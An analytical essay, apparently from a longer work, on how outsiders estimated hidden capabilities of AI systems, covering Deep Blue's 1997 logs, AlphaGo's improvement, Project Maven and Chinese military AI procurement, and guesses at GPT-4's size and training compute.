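One ordinary search process explains both. Deep Blue examined its possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a certain depth. It scored the positions it reached and assumed that each side would choose its best move. It then repeated the search one step deeper each time, for as long as its time allowed. It could take account of anything within the depth it reached, but not of what would happen later.

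Hyatt reproduces the machine's log for move 37. After 33 seconds Deep Blue had finished the tenth step of its search and still ranked the expected queen move first, with a score of 55 on its own scale. At the eleventh step it found a better answer for Black, which lowered the queen move's score to 32 and put the bishop move ahead with 37. It finished that step after 182 seconds and ran out of time at 199. With a little less time or a slower computer, it would have played the queen move. The choice that seemed to show a deep understanding of the position came from a five-point difference that appeared shortly before the machine had to move.

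Schaeffer and Plaat had given much the same explanation in 1997, without the log. They said that the queen move had come to look worse late in the search, and that Deep Blue could search far enough ahead to find the reasons for the bishop move but not the perpetual check, which lay a few steps deeper. However, they wrongly reported that Deep Blue had spent roughly 15 minutes on the move, about four and a half times the figure in the log. A sudden long think would have been a little suspicious, since it would have given a helper time to act, but the log shows that Deep Blue took close to its usual three minutes.

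Other programs offer a check that doesn't depend on IBM. Hyatt ran Crafty on old hardware, and it too began with the queen move, but the score collapsed after about six seconds and it settled on the bishop move within half a minute. Corbit later published a far deeper computer analysis in *Deep Blue*, which also chose the bishop move. The pawn exchange on move 36 is harder to reproduce. One enthusiast ran two strong commercial programs on the position, one for a day and the other for two days, and neither chose it. That leaves a small gap in the evidence, but programs with different evaluation functions often disagree about quiet positions, and grandmasters had given Deep Blue's evaluation function unusual attention.

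A surprising move is evidence of a hidden helper only if the machine would have been unlikely to play it unaided. Kasparov's mistake was to estimate that likelihood from the programs he knew, which were slower and had weaker evaluation functions. He had almost no games by Deep Blue itself to go on. He made the same mistake when he praised the machine. In an essay for Time two weeks after the match, he admired its "very human sense of danger" and thought the moment might mark a revolution in computer science worthy of a Nobel Prize. Whether he credited a grandmaster or a new kind of intelligence, he was explaining one move by a cause that nobody had observed, and the missed draw should have made him doubt both explanations.

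In *Deep Thinking* (2017), Kasparov went back over the games with modern chess programs. He came to respect the Deep Blue team more and to think less of the play on both sides. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* likewise notes that analysis of the logs revealed several big mistakes by the machine.

### IBM's refusal to show the logs

Kasparov could not have read any of this in 1997. During the match, he asked for printouts of the machine's calculations but did not get them. According to a news report from the last day, *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, IBM agreed on Saturday to give a copy to a neutral party, then said on Sunday night that it would not release the logs to Kasparov or the public. Tan thought parts of them might eventually appear in scientific journals. IBM published the complete logs in 2000, after turning down a rematch and retiring the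 machine, according to ChessBase's *Komodo 8*.

Kasparov's defenders can fairly say that IBM invited suspicion. It was opponent, sponsor and host, and it paid the supposedly impartial officials. It also had a great deal to gain. Its share price rose by more than four dollars after game 2, and it valued the match's publicity at $500 million. In *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, forum contributor sje accepts that IBM probably did nothing dishonest but argues that it misled the public by presenting the event as an ordinary match between equals. Deep Blue's team could study a career's worth of Kasparov's games, while he had no comparable record of the machine's play.

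This gave Kasparov better grounds for demanding the logs than for accusing the team of cheating. An honest team had good reason to refuse during the match, because the printouts would have shown him how the machine weighed positions while there were still games to play. A cheating team would have refused too, so the refusal was weak evidence either way. Continued secrecy became harder to defend once the match was over and that reason no longer applied. Kasparov also admitted that he had accepted the conditions beforehand.

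Publishing the files three years late could not fully repair the damage, because a determined sceptic could suppose that IBM had edited them. Kasparov's essay for Time had proposed a better solution, a new ten-game match with an independent organiser. Before the match, he wanted to see the logs of ten games that Deep Blue had played against a neutral opponent while his representative watched. Those logs would have let him judge the machine by its usual play.

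## AlphaGo, judged from five old games, 2014 to 2017

AlphaGo is a program for the board game Go, built by DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match. DeepMind published the games on 27 January 2016, which gave outsiders six weeks to judge whether the program could beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. Most professionals who made a prediction thought it could not. AlphaGo beat him 4–1 in March 2016. The program Lee faced had changed since its last known games, as had the version of Deep Blue that Kasparov faced after IBM rebuilt it in private.

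### Signs before the announcement

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring a position. From about 2005, programs worked around this with Monte Carlo tree search. They played random games to the end from each candidate move, counted the wins, and spent more time on the moves that won most often.

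*Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, July 2014) reported that this method had brought rapid progress at first and slower progress in recent years. The best program, Crazy Stone, played like a very strong amateur and could beat a top professional who gave it four free stones. The researchers expected programs to match the best humans eventually, with a little knowledge added to their random playouts, and did not mention neural networks.

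*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, says people had believed a win over a professional was at least a decade away. But two of the three works it cites for this were published in 2000 and 2002, when a forecast of a decade or more would have been correct. The third is a 2014 magazine article in which Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, wrongly guessed that it would take about ten years, and added that he disliked making predictions.

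Better evidence appeared that December. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) described a neural network trained on professionals' games that predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions. Without looking ahead, the network played as well as a leading search program that simulated two million positions per move. The approach was publicly known, since *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, reported 41–44% with a similar method the same month.

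The list of authors also showed whom DeepMind had hired. David Silver had written his doctoral thesis on computer Go, and Aja Huang was known for entering Go programs in online tournaments. Müller, one of the three researchers who had described the field that summer, had published papers with both men. Some amateurs noticed these hires. In February 2015, after Hassabis had talked about solving Go, the forum contributor Uberdude (2015) linked his remarks to the December paper and to Huang's presence at DeepMind, though another contributor was sceptical.

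An outsider could reasonably have guessed that DeepMind would combine such a network with tree search. The 2016 paper allows a check on how far that guess would have led. It uses Elo ratings, which convert a lead of Δ points into an expected score, meaning the share of games the higher-rated player should win:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Players with equal ratings can each expect to win 50% of their games, and a player rated 200 points higher can expect to win about 76%. On a single machine, AlphaGo with its move-predicting network and ordinary playouts was rated 2,416. That was 487 points above Crazy Stone but 492 below Fan Hui, so it should have won only about 6% of games against him. The rest of AlphaGo's strength came mainly from a second network, used to score positions, that DeepMind had not published. The public evidence therefore supported predicting a program far better than any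 before it, but did not clearly support predicting one that could beat a professional.

The strongest hint came from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Dario De Toffoli, an old friend from games tournaments, interviewed him on 21 October 2015, twelve days after the last game against Fan (*Transcript of Demis Hassabis Interview with Dario De Toffoli*, 2015). When De Toffoli suggested that there might be a surprise about Go, Hassabis agreed and said he expected "quite a big surprise" within a few months. In November the technology site Re/code reported nearly the same exchange under the headline *Google DeepMind Founder Says AI Machines Have Beat Board Game Go* (2015). American Go E-Journal's *Google's Artificial Intelligence Whiz Hints He's Cracked Go* (2015) relayed Re/code's report to Go players. Both headlines were right, but they went beyond the evidence because Hassabis had not said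 what the surprise was.

Professionals and officials seem to have paid less attention. Fan later said he went into his match wondering how many free stones he could give the program. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, expected Fan to win.

### How professionals read the games

AlphaGo's first network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Self-play supplied another 30 million positions, from which a second network learned to predict the winner. During a game, AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to examine. It scored each position it reached by averaging the second network's prediction with the result of a quick playout.

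Fan lost all five formal games, the first by 2.5 points and the others by resignation. The two also played five informal games at a faster pace, and Fan won two of them. DeepMind disclosed the results of the informal games but not the moves, so the professionals had only AlphaGo's wins to study.

Professional players were impressed by the games but saw limits. In American Go E-Journal's *Chinese Professionals React to the Historic AlphaGo Win* (2016), Shi Yue, who held the top rank of 9 dan, put AlphaGo at professional level but some distance below the best players. Ke Jie, the best young player in China, could not tell from the moves which side was the machine. Manning couldn't either, and noticed nothing inhuman except how the program managed its time. Myungwan Kim, another 9-dan professional, told the American Go E-Journal (2016) that the program might beat him but could not beat Lee.

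A participant on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open summarised Kim's reasons: AlphaGo calculated sequences well but followed common patterns where the position called for something else, undervalued the initiative, and sometimes played a high-level move at the wrong time. *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* (Kierulf, 2016) drew on Kim's analysis and reached a similar view. Kierulf, who writes Go software, pointed to a move in the second game that would have been locally correct in other circumstances but was a mistake on that board. He was confident that the October version was weaker than Lee.

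### Predictions for March

The professionals had judged AlphaGo's strength as of October, but the match would take place in March. Some of them recognised that the program could improve in between. Ke Jie thought the five games were "not that impressive" and found it scarier that the program would improve, but he still expected Lee to win. Li Zhe, a 6-dan professional, thought a machine might overtake humans in March or within a year. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

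Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected several other views in January. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance after hearing more about the program. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had followed Deep Blue's rematch closely, bet on the human. He recalled that Deep Blue began regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the champion. He thought AlphaGo might close the gap within a year or two, but compared it to a child prodigy without much experience.

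The comparison with chess was misleading because AlphaGo could gain experience much faster. According to the January paper, the first network trained for about three weeks on human games and then for one day through self-play, and the second trained for a week. Even allowing time to generate the self-play games, DeepMind could have repeated the whole process several times between October and March.

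Kierulf considered this more carefully than most, listing what DeepMind could do in five months, including training the second network on more positions, improving the playouts and using more computing power. He also noted that Google had chosen the opponent and date and expressed confidence. This was useful evidence because DeepMind knew how strong the current program was when it issued the challenge, while Lee knew only the old games. Kierulf expected AlphaGo to be much stronger in March but still predicted that Lee would win the match, losing a game or two.

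The amateurs who assigned probabilities did better on average. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) drew 571 forecasters. On the day before the match, their combined forecast gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance, and Metaculus, a similar site, gave it 64%. Both forecasts had been fairly stable since early February. Good Judgment Open's final figure of 98% came during the match, after AlphaGo had won two games. Individual forecasters disagreed widely. One on Good Judgment Open gave Lee a 65–75% chance of winning all five games, and another replied that the critical question was how much the program would improve by March.

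Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth with a brilliant 78th move, and lost the fifth. After two games, observers had gone from underestimating AlphaGo to overestimating it. Forecasters for Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* gave him only a 25% chance.

The match also cast doubt on some criticism of individual moves. After the first game, Kierulf (2016), in *Four More Games*, wondered whether to trust a professional who had called one of AlphaGo's moves slack, since the program might have been removing the last risk in a game it was already winning. AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin, so it would give up points for safety. A human judge who counted those lost points as an error would have underrated it.

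### Five months of improvement

DeepMind disclosed ratings for the different versions of AlphaGo in October 2017, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues. The paper introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. TPUs are Google's own AI chips, and GPUs are the graphics chips that most laboratories used.

| Version | Result | Chips | Elo rating |
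|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, around New Year 2017 | 60–0 against professionals online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The version that played Lee was 595 points above the one that played Fan. Dividing 595 by 400 gives 1.4875, and 10 to the power of −1.4875 is about 0.033. The expected score is therefore 1/1.033, or 97%, about 31 wins for every loss. (The paper prints the formula with e in place of 10, which would give 82%, but its own statement that 200 points mean a 75% chance of winning fits base 10.)

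These figures support the professionals' reading of the October version's games, but the professionals then used that reading to predict how a different version would do in March. Lee won one game in five against the March version, which implies that he was rated 241 points below it, at about 3,500. At that rating, he would have been expected to win 88% of games against the October version, which would have had about a 1% chance of winning a five-game match. One match is weak evidence for a rating, but even if Lee's true rating was 100 points lower, the October version would have had only about a 5% chance of winning the match.

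The 97% applies to games between the two versions, and the improvement against humans may have been smaller. A program that trains against itself can learn to exploit habits that other opponents do not share. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan and Lee because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". DeepMind's *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, made after the match with Lee, seem to rate the March version near 4,500, the top of the scale, well above the 3,739 published later. The human results reduce the bias, but there are too few of them to remove it.

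The 2017 paper also provides a check on Kierulf's list. DeepMind had improved the second network by training it on fast games AlphaGo played against itself, and had repeated the process several times. It had also enlarged both networks and trained them for longer. More computing power mattered less than outsiders might have thought. One press report gave the March version 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs, but DeepMind had already tested that configuration, the largest in the January paper, and it rated only 28 points above the one with 176 GPUs. Anyone who read that paper could have seen that closing the gap to Lee would take better training, not just extra chips. Chip counts would have been an even worse guide to later versions, since AlphaGo Master ran on 4 TPUs while AlphaGo Lee had used 48.

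On these ratings AlphaGo gained almost 120 points a month between October and March, and kept up nearly the same pace until the end of 2016. Outsiders could have roughly estimated in January how fast it was improving. The first AlphaGo paper rated a network much like the one of December 2014, playing without search, at 1,517. It rated the version that played Fan ten months later at 3,140, a gain of about 160 points a month. Much of this gain came from adding search, which DeepMind could do only once, so the pace was likely to fall. But Lee's lead over the October version was about 350 points, and AlphaGo could have closed that gap in five months at less than half the earlier pace. To judge a system from an old demonstration, an outsider needs to estimate how fast it is improving as well as how strong it was at the time.

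### The player called Master

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player using the name Magister began beating professionals on the Go server Tygem. The account was soon renamed Master and moved to a Chinese server. By 4 January it had won 60 games without a loss. Observers suspected a program because the account played about ten games a day with almost no breaks. Its strength was good evidence that the program was AlphaGo, the only one known to have won a match against a player of Lee Sedol's standing, but another company could have built a strong program in private. DeepMind confirmed on 4 January that Master was a new version of AlphaGo.

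The winning streak also showed that the program had improved again. If the March version had beaten each of these professionals 80% of the time, as it beat Lee, its chance of winning 60 straight games would have been about 1 in 650,000. A player needs to win 98.9% of games to have an even chance of such a streak. That requires a lead of about 775 rating points, or a rating of about 4,270 against opponents of Lee's strength. An unbeaten run can only suggest a minimum rating, and the disclosed rating of 4,858 is well above it. But the online games were fast, which favours machines, so the results were weaker evidence of how the program would perform in a slow match.

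This time, outsiders allowed for further progress. In January 2017, Metaculus forecasters answering *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) put the chance at 1%, and no human did. Ke Jie had said a year earlier that he was confident of beating AlphaGo then, but that it was "hard to say later". Ke, by then the world's top-ranked player, lost to the Master version in May 2017. When DeepMind (2017) published the ratings that October, it already had AlphaGo Zero, which was stronger than Master.

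## Military AI read from contracts and leaks, 2017 to 2026

DeepMind published AlphaGo's ratings nineteen months after the match with Lee, which allowed outsiders to score their forecasts. Armed forces rarely release such figures, so outsiders have judged military AI mostly from its costs, its suppliers and insiders' leaks. The best-documented case is the US military's Project Maven, which applies AI to drone and satellite imagery. For the Chinese military, outsiders have thousands of procurement notices but almost no other evidence to check them against.

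### Google's part in Project Maven

Robert Work, the US deputy secretary of defense, approved Maven in April 2017. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it and hired companies to write software that picks out people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Google was one of them, but it worked through a contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google without the company's approval. The public learned of the arrangement in March 2018. About a dozen employees resigned, and thousands signed a petition urging Google to swear off "warfare technology" (The Intercept, 2019).

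Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quoted emails from September 2017 in which Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million for Google over 18 months. Greene's figure was too low by a factor of 1.7, but she may have meant a shorter period, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year. Black added that spending was "budgeted at 250 M per year" as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue, but the phrase could also mean the whole programme's budget, which Google would have shared with other companies.

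The protesters mainly feared that Maven would help the military choose whom to kill. Its public defenders said it had nothing to do with targeting. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who conducted hundreds of interviews for a 2026 book on the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that targeting had been the intention and that the protesters' concerns were "well-founded". The protesters were right about where the programme was heading, though not necessarily about what Google's engineers were building in 2018. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept described software for detecting, classifying and, to a limited extent, tracking objects. An Army unit began testing Maven for targeting in 2020, after Google had left.

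Google's name was a poor guide to the quality of the software. Cukor had wanted to work with DeepMind, which had recently succeeded with AlphaGo, but got no reply. He then tried Google Brain, the company's other leading AI laboratory, without success, and ended up with Google's cloud business, which was looking for customers. An outsider who knew only that Google had the contract could easily have assumed that its best researchers were working on drone video.

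The protest also had less effect than it seemed to at the time. Google announced that it would not renew the contract, but its algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. Another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

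### Early praise and the first users

Officials had meanwhile described Maven as a great success. Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) described a trial of the software with a small drone at an undisclosed site in the Middle East. The software identified objects correctly about 60% of the time a few days into the trial, and around 80% after just over a week of updates. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Allen (2017) noted that defence leaders had complained for years that military AI lagged far behind commercial AI. The think tank CNAS (2017) summarised Allen's article as an account of Maven's "frankly incredible success" and its users' strong praise.

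People Manson interviewed described an early deployment in Somalia differently. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markings flickered on and off, and it marked almost everything. The special operators found this distracting and disconnected the software. Maven's team then sent someone who knew the analysts' work to sit among them and adjust the display. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human analyst had missed. But according to Kraus, more than half of the software's detections were wrong. Manson told Hendrix that the software remained "extremely shonky" for years.

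Both accounts may be accurate, since they appear to describe different places and may use different measures. If software finds 60 of the 100 vehicles in a video but also marks 70 rocks and shadows as vehicles, it has found 60% of the vehicles, but 54% of its detections are wrong. Someone reporting to Congress would naturally quote the first figure, while an analyst watching the video would notice the second. The early press reports did not make clear which measure they used.

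Later tests support the operators' caution. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy was no better than in the first days of the 2017 trial and well below the 80% it reached afterward, although the tests may have differed in difficulty. A program tuned for a week to one drone's video in one place can easily lose accuracy elsewhere. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that soldiers in the same corps noticed their algorithms getting worse as the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched them off when accuracy fell.

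### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco's study also contains the most striking evidence in Maven's favour. By then the project had produced the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir and others that combines imagery, maps and the positions of friendly forces, suggests targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. With this software and roughly 20 staff, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

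Maven's software misses many objects, but much of the hundredfold saving in staff came from tasks other than recognizing them. Before Maven, soldiers collected data, sought permission and matched weapons to targets largely by hand, and Army units had no easy access to satellite images. A system can save much of this work even if people still have to check each object it marks. An outsider who had judged Maven by its recognition scores alone would have underrated it.

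But the comparison comes from the people who built and used the system. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one exercise, but they deliberately left details of the system out of the study. They do not explain how the corps measured performance, or whether its targets were as hard to find as those in Iraq. The corps did use the system in a real war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Kraus writes, the corps passed the Ukrainians up to 70 possible targets on some days with Maven's help, and 267 on its busiest.

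The figures from 2026 are larger still and no easier to check. US Central Command said that it had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran, including a thousand in the first 24 hours, and that AI had cut some tasks from days or hours to seconds. It did not name the tools, but Manson's reporting identified them as the Maven Smart System and Claude, Anthropic's language model. GZERO Media (2026) relays her figure that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. These numbers measure speed, and outsiders still have no published count of how many suggested targets were mistakes. Manson doubts that people working at this pace have time to check the targets.

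Most recent disclosures about Maven come from Manson, even when different outlets carry them, so they do not confirm one another. Her access was exceptional, but Kraus wonders whether military leaders sometimes gave her a curated view. Other ways of learning about Maven have closed. In 2017, Black warned colleagues that the public could learn about the contract through freedom-of-information requests. The Pentagon exempted Maven from such requests soon after the protests, and the programme's budget is classified.

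### China's military, seen through its purchases

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) keeps its technical capabilities secret but publishes notices of many of its purchases to attract suppliers. CSET researchers have collected these notices for three studies. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) and *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) count contracts awarded by the PLA or state defence firms. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy.

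| Study | Period | AI-related documents | Sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | April–November 2020 | 343 awards, out of 18,354 public equipment contracts | Average of $240,000, for the 205 with values |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 2,857 awards to 1,560 organisations | $535.5 million in total, for the 2,090 with values |
| Probasco and colleagues | 2023–2024 | More than 9,000 requests | Mostly small budgets |

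In the first study, the researchers searched contract titles for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm". They found 523 contracts and removed 180 unrelated to AI, such as military education contracts that matched the word "learning". For the later studies, they combined keywords with a language model that read each document. All three studies define AI broadly, because Chinese notices often call equipment "intelligent" without explaining how it works.

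These documents are good evidence of what the military wants. More than a third of the 2020 contracts concerned autonomous vehicles, and almost a fifth concerned intelligence and surveillance. In the later requests, the military repeatedly sought ways to detect American ships and submarines, and once sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Contract awards also show who the suppliers are. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts and found that nearly three-quarters were firms with no declared state ownership. State-owned companies and research institutions with military ties still made up 11 of the 15 largest winners.

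Total spending is much harder to infer. Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They started from its official budget of $209 billion, took the 41% that goes on equipment, and applied the share of public contracts related to AI:

0.41 × $209 billion × 343/18,354 ≈ $1.6 billion

They called this a floor, because the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But they treated AI's share of contracts as its share of spending. Most of the AI contracts were small, and if those for ships and aircraft are much larger, AI's share of spending could be well below its share of contracts. The true figure could therefore be above or below $1.6 billion. The 2025 study's total works out at about $270 million a year, a sixth of the earlier estimate. The two figures don't contradict each other, because the earlier one extrapolates to the whole budget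 and the later one only adds up visible sums.

Even a complete set of notices would not show whether the systems work. In 1985 the CIA's analysts dated Soviet computers by their delivery to customers, whereas an award notice shows only that someone placed an order. In October 2020 the PLA's ground force ordered $900,000 worth of "drone swarm targets", and the researchers could not tell what an exercise with them would look like. Probasco and colleagues say they have no information on how the requested systems performed, or whether the PLA adopted any of them. Many requests had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA saw them as experiments that might fail. Press coverage tends to blur the difference between requesting a system and having one. The Decoder, describing the team's work on procurement requests, wrote that the PLA "is testing" systems for unmanned vehicles, cyber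 defence and ship tracking.

Secrecy also hides an unknown part of the record. About a quarter of all notices in the 2020 collection were marked confidential or secret, and the largest programmes may not have appeared at all. Outsiders are also losing the means to check each other's work. CSET published the raw award data from the 2021 study, but by 2026 the requests were no longer online, and the researchers withheld references to individual documents because they were sensitive. Official databases can contain fake contracts. Poulson reports that two naming OpenAI remained in US government procurement records after a security researcher planted them.

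Nobody can yet say by what factor the estimates of Chinese military AI are off. No Chinese officer has described the first users' complaints, as Americans did to Manson. The American record suggests that contract notices alone could be misleading, because the contract that put Google's software into Maven would have looked the same whether operators used the software or disconnected it.

### The idea of a secret government model

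Some people believe that governments, especially the US government, secretly have general-purpose AI models more capable than those of the leading companies. History gives them a reasonable basis for this belief. In the 1960s the US military was ahead of everyone else in much of high technology, and its codebreakers long knew more about cryptography than academic researchers did. The Manhattan Project showed that a government could hide an enormous scientific effort for years.

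The main argument against the belief is that such a model would need so many chips, people and buildings that outsiders would probably notice. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced AI chips, and a very large order would affect their sales and everyone else's supply. The chips would need a site with heavy power lines and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. The researchers would have to come from a small group, and rivals and data firms already follow their careers. If many of them suddenly left for unexplained jobs, their absence would be a clue like the one Flyorov noticed in 1942, when physicists abroad had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

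None of these obstacles is absolute. Epoch AI's survey of large sites covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. A government could train a model inside a commercial data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. A better training method might reduce the number of chips required. Money is less of a constraint than it used to be, since the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for AI-enabled command and control. Talent is probably the hardest to replace, because a government without the leading researchers would have to match the accumulated knowledge of several companies.

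Government purchases are stronger evidence because they don't depend on outsiders having searched everywhere. Cukor tried to recruit DeepMind in 2017 because he had nothing comparable. In 2026 the US military was using a commercial language model in a war. The PLA has requested the installation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Armed forces that had better models of their own would have little reason to accept a supplier's terms or the risk of losing the supplier. An especially secret agency could still keep a superior model from the rest of the government, so the purchases make a hidden superior model unlikely but don't rule it out.

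A narrower version of the belief is much more plausible. Governments have data that companies cannot get, and a specialised model trained on it may have no commercial equal. Maven's team gathered a large collection of images of Chinese ships, which Manson understands is still the strongest available, and video demonstrations showed its algorithms identifying Chinese destroyers. But sea spray on a drone boat's lens could make the software lose track of a ship, and the companies that built the drones preferred their own software. Governments may also have access to companies' unreleased models, or to less restricted versions of public ones. In either case the companies would know about the model, and its general ability would come from their work.

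### What the Anthropic dispute revealed

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 revealed some of this dependence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected that this wording would not rule out mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American company. Anthropic sued. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, although a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

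The most informative detail for an outsider is that the Pentagon had few alternatives to Anthropic. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* reports that Anthropic had been the only developer of AI models with classified status, so the Pentagon had to sign agreements with OpenAI and other rivals quickly. By May it had expanded its classified work to eight companies (CSET, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Google also made a deal, despite strong opposition from employees (Fortune, 2026). The Pentagon's reliance on these companies suggests that it had no equal or better model of its own, since it could have switched to one.

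Both sides had reasons to exaggerate during the quarrel, so these purchases are stronger evidence than their statements. They also suggest that Anthropic did not refuse all military work. The company had moved into classified networks early, and Manson reports that it entered a Pentagon competition to control swarms of drones by voice. The Pentagon did not select it.

The dispute revealed much less about what Claude did on those networks. Manson says nobody outside has access to the full use of Maven's tools in a classified setting, and she questions how much Anthropic could see of its own model's work. Outsiders do not know which targets Claude helped to choose, or how often it was wrong or overruled by an officer. After the Pentagon cancelled the contract, outsiders could not tell whether the military had stopped using Claude.

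## GPT-4's size and training compute, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The public could test the model, so its abilities were much easier to judge than those of software on a classified network. But OpenAI withheld the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the training compute. Outsiders had been guessing at these since 2021. Their best estimates are now about 1.8 trillion parameters and between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. These estimates depend heavily on a leak from July 2023 and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive in March 2024.

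### The rumour of 100 trillion parameters

The best-known early figure for GPT-4's size was 100 trillion parameters, about 56 times too high if the true number is 1.8 trillion. GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion. In Wired's August 2021 article *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*, Andrew Feldman, head of the chip maker Cerebras, said he had learned from OpenAI that GPT-4 would have "about 100 trillion parameters". He added that it would not be ready for several years. Cerebras had just announced a cluster that could run a network of 120 trillion parameters, and Feldman acknowledged that nobody had a model of that size. He had a commercial reason to mention a customer planning one, though he may only have been repeating somebody's long-term hopes.

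The same number also spread through a picture of a big purple circle. In March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the picture came from a talk Fridman had given when GPT-3 was new (The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In the talk, Fridman had compared language models with the human brain and its synapses, and had said "GPT-4" when he should have said "GPT-N", for some later model. Journalists then took a snapshot of the slide without the explanation.

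Altman had already rejected the figure in 2021, at an online meeting of about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reports his remarks from a summary that one user posted and later removed at Altman's request. Altman reportedly said that GPT-4 would handle only text, would probably not be much larger than GPT-3, and would need far more computing power. He also expected it to take in more text at once. Another attendee recalled him saying that the big changes would be in the model's structure rather than its parameter count.

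Altman was right about computing power and the longer input, but wrong that GPT-4 would be text-only, since it also accepts images. His remark about size is harder to judge. At 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4 would be ten times as large as GPT-3, but if it is a mixture-of-experts model, the part that runs for each token could be close to GPT-3's size. He was also speaking a year before OpenAI finished training the model, so its plans may have changed. His account was second-hand and unrecorded, but it was much closer than Feldman's.

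### A forecast from scaling laws

In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's release, *GPT-4 Predictions* (McAleese, 2023) estimated the model's training compute from the chips OpenAI might have used, then forecast its capabilities from that compute. McAleese assumed that OpenAI had used between 2,000 and 15,000 Nvidia A100 chips for one to six months, at about half their peak speed. Combining these ranges gave a median estimate of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with a 25% chance that the figure was above 9.7 × 10²⁴.

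DeepMind's scaling law for its model Chinchilla suggests how to divide a given amount of compute between parameters and data. McAleese used it to settle on 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. The law predicts an error of 1.87 for that combination, compared with 2.00 for GPT-3 and 1.69 for a perfect model.

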